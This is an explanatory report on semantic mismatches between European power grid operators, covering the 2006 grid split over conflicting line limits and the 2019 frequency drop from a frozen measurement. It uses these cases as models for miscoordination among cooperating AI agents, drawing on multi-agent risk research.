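# Semantic mismatches between power grid operators as a model for miscoordination among AI agents

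## How interconnected grids are run, and what a semantic mismatch is

An interconnected power grid is a network of power stations, high-voltage lines and customers. Many companies operate it together, each in its own territory, but electrically it is one machine. The grid of Continental Europe serves more than 400 million customers, according to *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The companies compete very little over how the grid is run, and all of them want it to keep running, since a collapse in one territory can spread to the next.

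Parties like these, with compatible aims and working equipment, might still cause a collapse because they read a shared signal differently. One possible case is 4 November 2006, when the European grid broke into three pieces and more than 15 million households lost power. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the operators' association, ruled out technical failure and extraordinary weather as causes. It blamed a breach of a security rule and poor coordination between companies. How much misreading contributed to either needs closer study. The same problem may arise with AI agents, which companies have begun to run in groups on shared systems, where one agent acts on what another has written or measured.

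### One frequency, and power that nobody can steer

A large generator is essentially a spinning magnet, and its speed sets the frequency of the alternating voltage it produces: 50 cycles a second (hertz, Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Machines on the same alternating-current network keep one another in step. A machine that runs slightly ahead of the rest delivers more power, which slows it down, and one that lags delivers less, which lets it speed up. A synchronous grid therefore has a single frequency, which in Europe's case holds from Portugal to Estonia. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for running European grids, defines system frequency as a value that one can measure anywhere in the synchronous area, with only minor differences between places over a span of seconds.

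Frequency also measures the balance between supply and demand. The network stores almost no energy, so production has to match consumption at every instant. When customers draw more than the turbines supply, the missing energy comes from the rotation of every machine on the grid, and they all slow down together. A surplus speeds them up. If the frequency falls far enough, automatic devices cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. Operators in Lisbon can detect from the frequency that power is short somewhere on the grid, but not where. To find out whether the shortage is its own, each area compares the power crossing its borders with the scheduled amount and corrects for frequency. The result is called the area control error, and the area's automatic controller drives it to zero.

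Voltage, by contrast, varies from place to place and depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that builds the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power does not travel far on a heavily loaded grid, so operators have to supply it locally. Where they run short, the voltage sags and may collapse.

Nobody can send power down a chosen line without costly equipment. Power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition that a path offers to alternating current. (This account follows the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The two governments set up the task force after that blackout, the largest of the North American cases discussed below.) Suppose two parallel lines carry 1,200 megawatts (MW) between the same two points, and the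 second has three times the impedance of the first. The first carries 900 MW and the second 300. If the first line opens, the second immediately carries the full 1,200 MW, four times its earlier load, without anyone ordering it. When a German operator opened a double line in November 2006, the flow on another line, which linked its grid to its neighbour's, rose by more than 600 MW. Traded power follows the same physics. UCTE observes that in a closely meshed network, flows across borders often differ considerably from the scheduled exchanges.

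Although the grids are interconnected, each operator controls only its own area. In Europe, a transmission system operator (TSO) runs the high-voltage grid of one area, usually a country or region. Its staff can have power stations there raise or lower their output, switch lines in and out and, as a last resort, cut off customers. In 2017 the European Commission provided for regional bodies to advise the TSOs, but it left each TSO to decide whether to take the advice and kept it responsible for the security of its own area. North America was divided into smaller areas at the time of the 2003 blackout, with about 140 control areas and 18 reliability coordinators that monitored wider regions. No operator can see the whole interconnected grid. European law defines a TSO's "observability area" as its own grid plus the parts of neighbouring and local grids that it monitors and models in real time.

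### Preparing for the next failure

Under the N-1 criterion, operators run the grid so that the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator, will not start a chain of further failures. The European wording in force in 2006 let a transmission system operator (TSO) accept some loss of supply in its own area, provided that the loss was predictable, local and harmless to the wider system. North American policy also gave operators at most 30 minutes after an element was actually lost to return the system to a state in which it could survive the loss of another.

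If each of the two parallel lines in the earlier example has a limit of 1,000 MW, then at 900 and 300 MW neither is over its limit and no alarm sounds. The grid is still insecure, because losing either line would put 1,200 MW on the other, so the operator has to reduce the total transfer to 1,000 MW. An operator who believed each line's limit was 1,300 MW would run the same check, with accurate measurements and correct arithmetic, and conclude that the grid was secure. Because the check concerns an outage that hasn't happened, no observation would expose the error until a line was lost.

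"The limit of the line" can also mean different values to different people. Current heats the conductor and makes it sag towards whatever is underneath, so a line has a thermal limit, and commonly two, one for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies. It can also have stability limits, which are the most power it can carry before some disturbance would pull generators out of step or drag the voltage down. A company may set a warning value below any of these limits.

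To run the check, an operator needs to know the present state of the grid. Instruments report flows, voltages and switch positions at intervals from a few seconds to several minutes, but only for some of the equipment. Software called a state estimator fills the gaps by combining the measurements with a model of the network, including which lines are in service, to compute the most likely voltage at every node and flow on every line. A second program then simulates the loss of elements one at a time and tests for overloads. If the model has a line in service that is really out, the measured flows will not fit it, and the estimator will either find no solution or return one with a large error, which reveals that something is wrong. A wrong limit produces no such symptom, because limits are not used in the equations for flow and voltage and are only compared with the results afterwards.

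A protection relay automatically disconnects equipment when a measured value crosses its setting, and it can do so in less than a tenth of a second. The most common type on transmission lines, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so the apparent impedance drops and the relay opens the line. The relay's settings cover three zones. The first covers 80% of the line and has no delay. The second covers the whole line and slightly more, with a short delay. The third extends well beyond the far end, has the longest delay, and serves as a backup in case another relay or breaker fails.

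A heavy overload on a grid with sagging voltage can produce much the same ratio of voltage to current as a fault. If the voltage halves and the current doubles, the apparent impedance drops to a quarter, whether or not there is a short circuit. The relay then disconnects a sound line just when the grid needs it, the power moves to other lines, and more relays operate. The Task Force concluded that human intervention cannot stop such a cascade once it has started. Like an operator, a relay acts on an interpretation of a shared signal, but an engineer fixed that interpretation in advance by choosing the relay's settings. The two ends of a line can belong to companies that use different settings, as on one German line in 2006.

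### What counts as a semantic mismatch

Here, a shared signal is a measurement, limit, status or message that two or more parties act on. A semantic mismatch exists when two parties interpret such a signal differently without knowing it.

Database researchers have long studied a closely related problem. In *Addressing the Challenges of Aggregational and Temporal Ontological Heterogeneity* (2005), Madnick and Zhu of the MIT Sloan School of Management describe looking up DaimlerChrysler's price-earnings ratio in four financial services within minutes and getting 11.6, 5.57, 19.19 and 7.46. All four figures were correct, because the services measured earnings over different periods. One used the last quarter, while others used a full year, which could be a calendar year, a fiscal year or the past twelve months. A trader who used one service yesterday and another today could conclude that the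 share had become a bargain overnight. Madnick and Zhu attribute the problem to a mismatch between the source's unstated assumptions and the receiver's expectations.

Operators who once agreed on what a label means can still end up with a mismatch, because the meaning can change while the label stays the same. In another of Madnick and Zhu's examples, a table of IBM's share price in Frankfurt shows an abrupt drop that never took place. The drop appears because the implied currency changed from marks to euros. Madnick and Zhu also point out that people have legitimate reasons to represent and interpret data differently. Two operators may well have good reasons to rate the same line differently, and the harm comes from not knowing that they do.

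On a grid, meanings can come apart in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

- Object: an operator reports "900 MW on the northern line" for one of its two circuits, and the neighbour takes it for the total of both.
- Unit or sign: one area writes +300 MW for an export, the other reads it as an import, and their plans are 600 MW apart.
- Limit: one company treats 1,000 MW as what a line can carry all day, the other as what it can carry for a quarter of an hour.
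- Freshness: a control room takes a flow of 400 MW for the present value when it is twenty minutes old.
- Required response: one operator sends "line heavily loaded" as a request to reduce the flow, and the other files it as information.

Madnick and Zhu's catalogue of database problems has close counterparts for objects and units but not for required responses. This is probably because a database user mostly wants to know a value, while a grid operator also has to act on it.

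A problem is a semantic mismatch if the parties could have fixed it just by learning how each other read the signal, with no new measurement and no change in what anyone wanted. A party that never received the signal lacked data, so explaining the signal's meaning would not have helped. A faulty meter gives a reading that is wrong under every interpretation. Stale data is harder to classify. If a power flow reading was accurate twenty minutes ago but is wrong now, whether to call it bad data or a misreading depends largely on whether it came with a timestamp. Real disturbances tend to mix all of these problems.

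Conflicts of interest are a separate problem from semantic mismatches, and AI safety research has terms for the difference. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI systems by the agents' goals and whether they are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a common goal. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers fix prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, restates this division.

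Grid operators fit the first of those definitions only loosely. Read strictly, it requires identical preferences over outcomes, as with team-mates who win a prize together or not at all, and two TSOs can disagree over which of them should pay for a remedy. But Hammond and colleagues also include cases with a large common interest, such as two self-driving cars on one road, where the harm from a collision would far outweigh anything either could gain by risky overtaking. This broader sense suits grids, so miscoordination here means a bad joint outcome among parties whose aims are compatible.

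A semantic mismatch is one cause of miscoordination. Parties can also miscoordinate when they understand every signal the same way but choose incompatible plans. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues falls near the boundary between the two. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model long since superseded, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the US convention, and another to pull over to the left, following the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Both models received the same signal, an ambulance behind them, but differed on the response it required. The experiment shows that a common goal does not make up for such a difference, but because the researchers created the difference on purpose, it does not show how often such differences arise unplanned.

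### AI agents as parties to a shared system

In this report, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running code, editing a database or placing an order. It may also exchange messages with other agents. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and concede that it is not always clear which ones qualify.

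Such an agent resembles a control room in some ways. It sees only its instructions, the messages it has received and whatever its tools return, much as a TSO's view is limited to its observability area. It can act without asking permission at every step. Its actions also affect other agents through whatever they share, perhaps a code repository or a stock of goods, even if they exchange no messages, much as one operator's switching puts power on a neighbour's line. Suppose an agent marks a piece of software "ready" because it has finished writing it, and a second agent, whose job is to publish whatever is ready, takes the word to mean tested. Both have the same goal and neither has malfunctioned.

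Agents that coordinate in ordinary language need to connect the same words to the same actions. Hammond and colleagues note that this becomes harder when the agents' designers have given them different interfaces to a domain's tools. Open protocols now supply common formats for exchanges between agents and tools (MCP) and between agents (A2A). Hammond and colleagues also think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to decrease as models become better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse.

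## Two limits for one power line: the European grid split of November 2006

Investigators of the disturbance of 4 November 2006 published the limits that two neighbouring companies applied to the line that failed first. The two sets differ by hundreds of amperes (A), so readers can work out how each control room would have interpreted the same current. It is harder to tell how much the difference contributed to the split, because one of the companies had also skipped a basic security check.

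Three companies matter most here. E.ON Netz ran the high-voltage grid of northern Germany, RWE ran the grid to its west, and TenneT ran the Dutch one.

### A ship and a change of date

The Meyer shipyard is in Papenburg, on the river Ems. Its largest ships cannot pass safely under Conneforde-Diele, a 380-kilovolt double line that crosses the river between the yard and the North Sea, so E.ON Netz switches the line off for them. It had done so 14 times since 1995. On 18 September 2006 the yard requested a shutdown at 01:00 on 5 November for a cruise ship, the Norwegian Pearl. E.ON Netz studied the case, found no violation of the N-1 criterion, and informed RWE and TenneT, whose own studies showed that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz and TenneT also agreed to reduce the transmission capacity across their border by 350 MW during the shutdown.

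Around noon on 3 November the yard asked to bring the passage forward by three hours, to 22:00 on the 4th, and E.ON Netz agreed. UCTE is inconsistent about whether E.ON Netz ran a new analysis first. Its chronology mentions one that found no violation, but according to its chapter on causes, E.ON Netz judged a contingency analysis unnecessary and relied on experience. The inquiry report by the French energy regulator CRE, *Rapport d’enquête de la Commission de régulation de l’énergie* (2007), also found that E.ON Netz agreed without a new study.

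RWE and TenneT learned of the new time only at 19:00 that evening. The forecast file that E.ON Netz had sent to all European operators the day before still showed the line in service. The operators could not repeat the reduction in cross-border trade, because the auction rules did not allow capacity to be reduced after 08:00 the previous day, and the yard's request had come four hours later. TenneT did adjust a phase shifter, a transformer that steers some power onto other paths, to relieve one of the lines between Germany and the Netherlands.

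At 21:29 E.ON Netz calculated the flows that would result from opening the double line and found none above its limit. Its staff did not run the N-1 check but assumed from experience that the grid would pass it. A minute later RWE ran a full N-1 calculation, but only for its own grid, and again found it "highly loaded but secure". Both neighbours gave their consent by telephone. E.ON Netz opened the first circuit at 21:38 and the second at 21:39.

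### One current, two sets of limits

Power moved to lines further south, as expected. Alarms for two of these lines sounded immediately in the E.ON Netz control room. The company's internal rules allowed an overload of up to 25% for a limited time, so the staff saw no need to act.

At 21:41 RWE telephoned about a different line, Landesbergen-Wehrendorf, which joined the two companies' grids. E.ON Netz operated the Landesbergen end and RWE the Wehrendorf end. The line was carrying about 1,780 A, and RWE pointed out that its own safety limit was 1,795 A. UCTE later set out the limits in force at the two ends:

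| | E.ON Netz (Landesbergen) | RWE (Wehrendorf) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous thermal capacity | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Alarm | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for at most one hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay opens the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

The companies agreed on the line's thermal capacity but set different limits on the current they would accept, because each calculated its limit from the relay at its own end. RWE set its limit at 95% of its relay setting, or 1,995 A, and its alarm at 90% of that limit. E.ON Netz had a much higher relay setting and set its limit at 85% of it, or 2,550 A.

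Practically the same current flows through both ends of a line, and either relay can open it, so the line disconnects at the lower of the two settings. The range that E.ON Netz considered acceptable extended 450 A above RWE's setting, which was the lower one. A dispatcher at E.ON Netz who saw 2,300 A on the screen could reasonably have thought there was up to an hour to respond, but RWE's relay would have disconnected the line within seconds.

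E.ON Netz's alarms didn't help, because the current had already passed the lower of its two thresholds and the upper one was only 100 A below the current at which the line would open. When RWE called, the current was 770 A below the highest value that E.ON Netz accepted and 215 A below the highest that RWE accepted. If E.ON Netz had applied its own 85% rule to the lower of the two relay settings, its ceiling would have been 1,785 A, and the current was already almost that high.

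Control room staff spoke again at 21:46, 21:50 and 21:52, this time with Vattenfall, another German operator. They agreed that the situation was tight, but E.ON Netz still saw no immediate need to change the output of power stations.

### The last manoeuvre

Shortly after 22:00, the flow on the line rose by about 130 MW in eight minutes. UCTE attributes some 70 MW of this to power exchanges between Germany and the Netherlands, which commonly shift on the hour as schedules change, and another 30 MW to three power stations in E.ON Netz's area. None of these changes was unusual. By 22:06 the current had reached roughly 1,900 A, which set off RWE's alarm, and RWE called to ask for urgent action.

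By then the E.ON Netz dispatchers had few remedies left. Power stations would have needed at least 15 minutes to change their output, and under German rules, operators had to try switching measures, which cost nothing, before paying generators. The dispatchers decided to couple two busbars, the heavy conductors to which a substation's lines connect, at Landesbergen. E.ON Netz normally kept these two separate to limit short-circuit currents. The dispatchers expected the coupling to take about 80 A off the line to Wehrendorf, but they had not calculated its effect. According to the European energy regulators' inquiry, ERGEG's *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), E.ON Netz relied on the general rule that a more closely meshed grid spreads its load more evenly. The dispatchers closed the coupler at 22:10:11 without consulting RWE, because they thought there was no time.

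When UCTE simulated the manoeuvre afterwards, the current on the line to Wehrendorf rose by 67 A. The general rule held for part of the substation. One pair of parallel circuits had been carrying 1,032 MW on one busbar and 233 MW on the other, and after the coupling each carried 621 MW. But the Wehrendorf line had been connected to only one of the busbars. Once the coupler closed, power from the other busbar could reach it too, and its flow rose from 1,225 to 1,274 MW.

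Two seconds after the coupling, at 22:10:13, RWE's relay opened the line at 2,120 A. Subtracting the simulated increase of 67 A suggests that the current was already near 2,050 A before the coupling. If the manoeuvre had worked as hoped, it would have left about 1,970 A, still above RWE's alarm threshold and 130 A below the relay setting. Similarly, UCTE does not count the coupling as a cause because the grid was already insecure.

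### Three grids for 38 minutes

The power from the lost line moved to neighbouring lines, which then overloaded. Fourteen German lines opened within 14 seconds, eight of them in the last second. As the parts of the grid fell out of step, the voltage between them collapsed, and relays in Austria, Hungary and Croatia opened more lines. By 22:10:29 the European grid had split into western, north-eastern and south-eastern parts, each with its own frequency.

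The western part, which stretched from Portugal to western Germany and included Italy, had been importing about 9,000 MW from the east. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Automatic devices then cut off nearly 17,000 MW of customer demand, some of it disconnected manually by operators in Italy, and another 1,600 MW of pumps at storage plants disconnected.

Much of that was needed only because around 10,900 MW of generation in the west had also disconnected, about 40% of it wind power. Large power stations have to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, and only one of them, a 700 MW unit in Spain, disconnected. Standards for small units on local distribution networks were looser, and wind turbines and combined heat and power plants typically had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. The grid therefore lost a good part of its small generators before the frequency fell to about 49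 Hz, when operators began the main emergency measure of cutting off customers. UCTE estimates that the split alone accounted for about 9,000 MW of the demand cut off, so the loss of generators nearly doubled the figure.

In the north-east, the problem was a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, and the frequency rose to 51.4 Hz. Here the sensitivity of wind turbines helped at first, since 6,200 MW of them disconnected and brought the frequency down to 50.3 Hz. Minutes later they began to reconnect automatically, because their controls were set to do so once voltage and frequency were back within an accepted range, even though the area still had too much power. The transmission operators could neither see most of these units in real time nor stop them. Thermal power stations in Poland and the Czech Republic had to reduce their output to compensate, which sent wind power eastwards across lines that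 were not built for it. One Polish line reached 120% of its limit and a Czech one 140%, and UCTE saw a danger that the area would break up again. The south-eastern area was short of only about 770 MW and did not cut off any customers.

After several failed attempts, operators reconnected the western and north-eastern parts at 22:47 and the south-eastern part two minutes later. Conditions were back to normal everywhere in under two hours. UCTE reports that more than 15 million households lost power, whereas CRE gives the same number once for customers and once for inhabitants, which can hardly both be right. According to UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, this was the worst disturbance in the association's history by the number of operators involved and the size of the frequency deviation.

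### How much of it was a misreading

E.ON Netz told the investigators that its dispatchers did not know the relay settings at Wehrendorf. RWE said it had supplied them through an exchange of protection data among the German operators, last updated in September 2003, and had received E.ON Netz's settings in return. UCTE reports both statements without choosing between them. Its committee was not well placed to choose, because it consisted of the operators themselves, with a chairman from TenneT, and did not audit the information they supplied. ERGEG had no independent check on that information either.

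The two statements are compatible, because a company can have a number that its dispatchers have never seen. In *Why has it happened again*, the electrical engineer Bialek accepts that the dispatchers did not know. ERGEG looks at the company as a whole, notes that RWE had sent the information in advance, and calls ignoring it "another main cause of the event".

The three inquiries describe the telephone calls differently. According to UCTE, RWE gave its safety limit of 1,795 A at 21:41 and mentioned the relay settings in one of the calls. According to CRE, RWE already mentioned the relay setting at 21:41. ERGEG reports that RWE gave two figures in the 21:41 call, 1,800 A and 1,990 A. Its main text describes 1,990 A as the value at which the protection trips, while its annex describes it as the maximum accepted value. Going by the published limits, the annex is right and the relay was set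 about 100 A higher. The regulators had three months and all the documents, and still gave one number two meanings. A dispatcher who heard it over the telephone on a busy evening could easily have done the same, though none of the accounts establishes what the E.ON Netz staff understood.

Even a dispatcher who understood the number might have waited, because at 21:41 the current was still below every limit that RWE had named. RWE seems to have meant the call as a warning, and E.ON Netz seems to have taken it as information. Quoting the figure more precisely would not have removed this difference over the required response. According to CRE, E.ON Netz misjudged the urgency because it was late to take the other relay's setting into account.

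A value that one company sends to another can affect decisions only after somebody enters it in the systems that operators use. At E.ON Netz, the figure of 2,100 A had apparently not reached the control room's alarm thresholds, the table of accepted overloads or the software that simulates outages. E.ON Netz's upper alarm was still at 2,000 A and its ceiling at 2,550 A more than three years after RWE's last update. ERGEG therefore wanted simulation models to include the exact relay settings, and the companies at either end of a line to agree on those settings. A common data model that labels each limit by kind and duration would have made the number harder to misread, but somebody at E.ON Netz would still have had to enter the number.

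UCTE listed the unchecked N-1 criterion first of its two main causes, and there is a good argument for that order. Its simulations show that, with the double line open, the loss of either of two other lines would have pushed the current at Wehrendorf above 2,100 A and opened the line at once. If E.ON Netz had run the calculation with its own limits, it might not have recognised this as serious, because they treated a current between 2,100 and 2,550 A as tolerable for an hour. But the simulations also show that on two other routes, the loss of one circuit would have pushed the remaining one past its alarm threshold, in some cases by more than 25%, which even E.ON Netz's rules did not allow. A proper calculation would therefore have shown E.ON Netz that the grid was insecure, even if its staff did not know about RWE's relay.

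The wait is the part of the event that the wrong limit explains best. RWE's first call, at 21:41, came 29 minutes before the split, which was about twice the minimum time for changing the output of power stations. ERGEG thinks there would also have been time to put the double line back into service. An operator who believed that the line would open at 2,100 A had a strong reason to start one of these measures at once, while one who believed it could carry 2,550 A for an hour could reasonably wait and watch. The relay setting also mattered, because if the relays at both ends had been set to 3,000 A, the line would probably have held at 2,120 A and the dispatchers could have kept looking for a remedy.

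A second mismatch may have involved the word "secure", although the inquiries don't describe it that way. When the companies conferred at about 21:30, each reported that its calculations gave no reason to call off the switching. RWE had simulated outages in its own grid but not in E.ON Netz's, since no European rule defined how far the check had to extend. E.ON Netz had calculated the flows with every other line in service and had guessed what would happen if one of them failed. Together, the answers suggested that the whole region was secure, but nobody had simulated the loss of a line inside E.ON Netz's grid. If RWE had known what its neighbour's "no violation" covered, it might well have objected.

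The N-1 criterion left room for this. ERGEG compared practice in several European countries and found that some counted the loss of a busbar, or of both circuits of a double line, as a single event while others did not. Austria repeated the N-1 calculation every two minutes, Belgium every fifteen, and the Czech Republic "when necessary". E.ON Netz's control room had no automatic tool for it. The inquiries differ on what the company's own rules required. UCTE states that dispatchers had to check the criterion before opening the line, while ERGEG understood that a calculation was at the control centre's discretion. Perhaps the rule required a check but did not rule out an estimate. CRE concluded that the staff had followed their internal rules, and it blamed those rules and poor coordination between companies rather than the "human errors" that E.ON Netz had suggested.

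Bialek goes further and attributes the event to the same institutional weakness as the blackouts of 2003, with each company looking after its own area while trade pushed more power across all of them. On that view the two limits are a symptom, though a specific one. The evidence fits lost knowledge better than a difference of interpretation, because E.ON Netz had access to RWE's setting as a company but its control room worked from another number. For the people on shift, this was a semantic mismatch over the limit until RWE read out its figures. After the calls, the failure to act had more to do with procedure than with the mismatch. The missing N-1 calculation probably mattered most, and it had nothing to do with how anyone read a limit.

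## A stale measurement taken for a live one: the January 2019 frequency drop

From the afternoon of 9 January 2019 until the morning of 11 January, the frequency of the Continental European grid ran slightly low because an automatic controller in Germany was using old power flow readings as if they were current. On the evening of 10 January, this small shift coincided with a larger, routine dip, and the frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the furthest it had been from 50 Hz since the split of 2006. Only industrial customers whose contracts allowed it lost power.

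Most of this account comes from *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, the report of a task force that ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association, set up after the drop. The controller belonged to TenneT Germany, the German arm of the Dutch operator. Its neighbour APG runs the Austrian grid. Amprion, another German operator, is the coordination centre that monitors the frequency for the northern half of the continent, and Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, does the same for the southern half.

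### How an area finds its own imbalance

Each area's controller computes the area control error (ACE), its measure of the area's own imbalance, every 4 to 10 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2024* (2025):

ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) + K × Δf

Here Δf is the deviation from 50 Hz, which is negative when the frequency is low. K, in megawatts per hertz, is how strongly the area responds by itself to a change in frequency. A negative ACE means the area is short of power, and the controller orders more output until the ACE returns to zero.

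Suppose a power station fails and the grid loses 1,000 MW. Stations across the continent automatically raise their output as the frequency falls. With a combined K of 27,000 MW/Hz, ENTSO-E's figure for 2019, the frequency settles 37 millihertz (mHz) below its target. An area with a tenth of the total K exports 100 MW more than scheduled. Its frequency term is −100 MW, so its ACE is zero and its controller does nothing. Only the area that lost the station has a nonzero ACE, −1,000 MW, and its controller has to replace the missing power.

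This arrangement relies on a conservation law. Whatever one area exports, another imports, so the actual exports of all areas add up to zero. Their scheduled exports do too. When ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) adds up the formula over all areas, both export terms disappear and a simple equation remains, in which K is the total for the whole grid:

Sum of all ACEs = K × Δf

If every controller brings its ACE to zero, the frequency has to be exactly 50 Hz. But suppose that one area's measured export is higher than its true export by an error E. Its controller brings the true ACE plus E to zero, which leaves the true ACE at −E. If all the other areas are at zero, the sum is −E, and therefore:

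Δf = −E / K

The shift lasts as long as the error does. No other controller corrects it, because the other areas' ACEs are zero, just as they are when those areas help a neighbour that has lost a power station. The area at fault also computes an ACE of zero, so its controller doesn't act either.

### A dead link that looked like a steady flow

At 13:25 on 9 January, a telecommunication link failed between APG's substation at St. Peter and TenneT's at Simbach. The link had carried the measured flows on four power lines between Germany and Austria to TenneT's southern control centre. The equipment sent a value only when the flow had changed. After the failure no new values arrived, and the controller kept using the last ones, which added up to an export of 723 MW.

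Sending a measurement only when it changes reduces traffic, but it means that receiving no new data implies the flow is unchanged. A dead link also delivers no new data, so the controller could have distinguished the two cases only with a further signal, such as a regular message confirming that the link still worked.

When the link failed, German wind farms were producing 34,000 MW. Over the following day their output fell to as little as 4,000 MW, and the export to Austria on the four lines shrank and then became an import of up to 330 MW. The controller still counted an export of 723 MW. It therefore computed a false surplus and ordered power stations to produce less, until the area really was short by the amount of the error. The area looked balanced to TenneT's staff. TenneT also sent the frozen values to Amprion, which used them to compute Germany's overall balance, so that looked normal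 too. APG's controller used another source for the same lines and had correct values throughout.

The event began as an equipment failure, which would have done little harm if TenneT had known that the controller's reading was old. It was a semantic mismatch because TenneT took an old measurement for a current one. TenneT already had correct, current readings of the same four lines from Simbach and used them in its general monitoring system. If the controller had displayed "no value since 13:25", TenneT could have switched to the Simbach readings.

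### How large the shift should have been

When the true flow was an import of 330 MW, the frozen reading overstated exports by 723 + 330 = 1,053 MW. Dividing by 27,000 MW/Hz gives a shift of 0.039 Hz, or 39 mHz. (ENTSO-E's report of 2021 uses a K of about 30,000, which would make it 35 mHz.)

ENTSO-E reports a frequency shift of up to 60 mHz. That would require an error of 1,620 MW, but in the same report ENTSO-E puts the error at no more than 1,000 MW and does not reconcile the figures. A power shortage in Serbia, North Macedonia and Montenegro, which balance their grids jointly, explains part of the gap. They were 83 MW short on average, much as in previous months, which lowers the frequency by about 3 mHz. ENTSO-E classes this shortage as an intentional deviation, so it was not a misreading. About 18 mHz remains unexplained.

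Electric clocks provide a separate check. Some keep time by counting grid cycles, fifty to the second, so they run slow when the frequency is low. Operators track how far such a clock would lag behind atomic time. Between 10:00 and 21:00 on 10 January the lag grew from 43 to 71 seconds, so the frequency averaged 35 mHz below 50 Hz. This is close to the formula's result, and it suggests that the 60 mHz drop was a brief low in which ordinary fluctuations added to the shift.

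The clock data fit less well with ENTSO-E's figure of 30 mHz for the average shift. Over the whole event the lag grew by 70 seconds, which corresponds to only 22 mHz. ENTSO-E may have measured the shift from 50.010 Hz, the frequency operators normally aim for when clocks are more than 20 seconds slow, though it doesn't say so. If it did measure from that target, the average for those eleven hours would be 45 mHz below it, a little more than the formula can account for.

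### Why the checks found nothing

The alarms then in use were too coarse to detect a shift this small. Operators had a procedure for deviations of more than 50 mHz that lasted 15 minutes, or more than 100 mHz that lasted five minutes. A separate rule, based on clocks, called for extra measures at a lag of 60 seconds. The lag was 14 seconds when the link failed and still only 58 seconds at 15:46 the next day, more than 26 hours later. ENTSO-E concluded that the clock limits were too wide.

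Amprion noticed the low frequency at about 10:00 on 10 January. It worked with Swissgrid to look for an area whose ACE could explain the low frequency, but they found none. The reported ACEs even added up to a positive number, which the conservation law rules out when the frequency is low. The two companies correctly concluded that at least one operator was using wrong data.

They could also have estimated the size of the error, although ENTSO-E mentions no such calculation. With the frequency 30 mHz low, the true ACEs had to add up to about −810 MW. A reported sum above zero therefore meant that an operator was overstating exports by more than 810 MW. Amprion and Swissgrid could not tell from the sum which operator it was, so they had to ask every operator to check its own systems.

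At 17:00 Amprion telephoned TenneT, whose staff checked the controller's inputs. The controller had a "first" and a "second" value for each line, supposedly as a safeguard, and for the lines on the Austrian border the two were identical. Both came from a single reading that TenneT's equipment had split in two, so comparing them could never have revealed a fault. According to ENTSO-E, the mistaken belief that the measurement was fail-safe delayed discovery of the fault. Two separate instruments would probably have differed slightly, so the perfect agreement might have been a warning.

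At 23:00 TenneT called all its neighbours and compared the flows line by line, and again everything matched. TenneT's staff were reading correct values from their general monitoring system, but the controller used different ones. The neighbours had confirmed the true flow on each line, and TenneT took this to mean that the controller was using the true flows.

TenneT found the fault on the morning of 11 January by comparing the controller's inputs with the flows in its own monitoring system. It corrected the inputs at 09:37, 44 hours after the link had failed. The comparison needed no information from any other company, so TenneT could have made it at 17:00 on 10 January.

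### Nine o'clock in the evening

By then the frequency had already reached its lowest point. The frozen measurement contributed to the drop, but the main cause was the way companies trade electricity in Europe. They trade it in fixed blocks of time, many of them an hour long in 2019. Power stations change their output quickly at the start of a block, while consumption changes gradually. As demand falls in the evening, output drops ahead of it on the hour and the frequency dips, usually for 15 to 20 minutes. Engineers call this a deterministic frequency deviation because it comes at predictable times. Solar power changes slowly and can soften these deviations, as *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026) points out, but this drop came at nine o'clock on a January evening, when there was no solar power.

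At 21:02 on 10 January the frequency was 192 mHz below 50 Hz. ENTSO-E attributes about 60 mHz of this to the long-lasting shift, whereas the formula gives at most 39 mHz for the frozen measurement. The hourly deviation therefore accounted for between 132 and 153 mHz, or roughly 70 to 80% of the total. Hourly deviations alone had caused drops almost as large before, including one of 168 mHz on 6 February 2018. The conservation law also held once ENTSO-E had corrected the German figure. The ACEs at the lowest point then added up to −4,766 MW, which implies a deviation of 177 mHz.

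In France, an automatic scheme disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial demand within 30 seconds, and four minutes later the German operator Amprion disconnected another 124 MW by hand. The Serbian operator had seen the low frequency and kept a 300 MW pumped-storage unit generating instead of switching it off as planned. Europe's operators hold 3,000 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover the sudden loss of two large power stations, and nearly all of that capacity was in use. Another large failure in those minutes could have forced operators to cut off customers who had not agreed to be disconnected.

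Operators disagreed at first about how to describe the cause. According to ENTSO-E's *Frequency drop in Continental Europe* (2019), issued on 16 January, the measurement error "cannot explain the frequency drop". A day later, Swissgrid's *Causes of frequency drop of 10 January still under investigation* (2019) repeated nearly the same text but stated, more accurately, that the error could not explain the "entire" drop.

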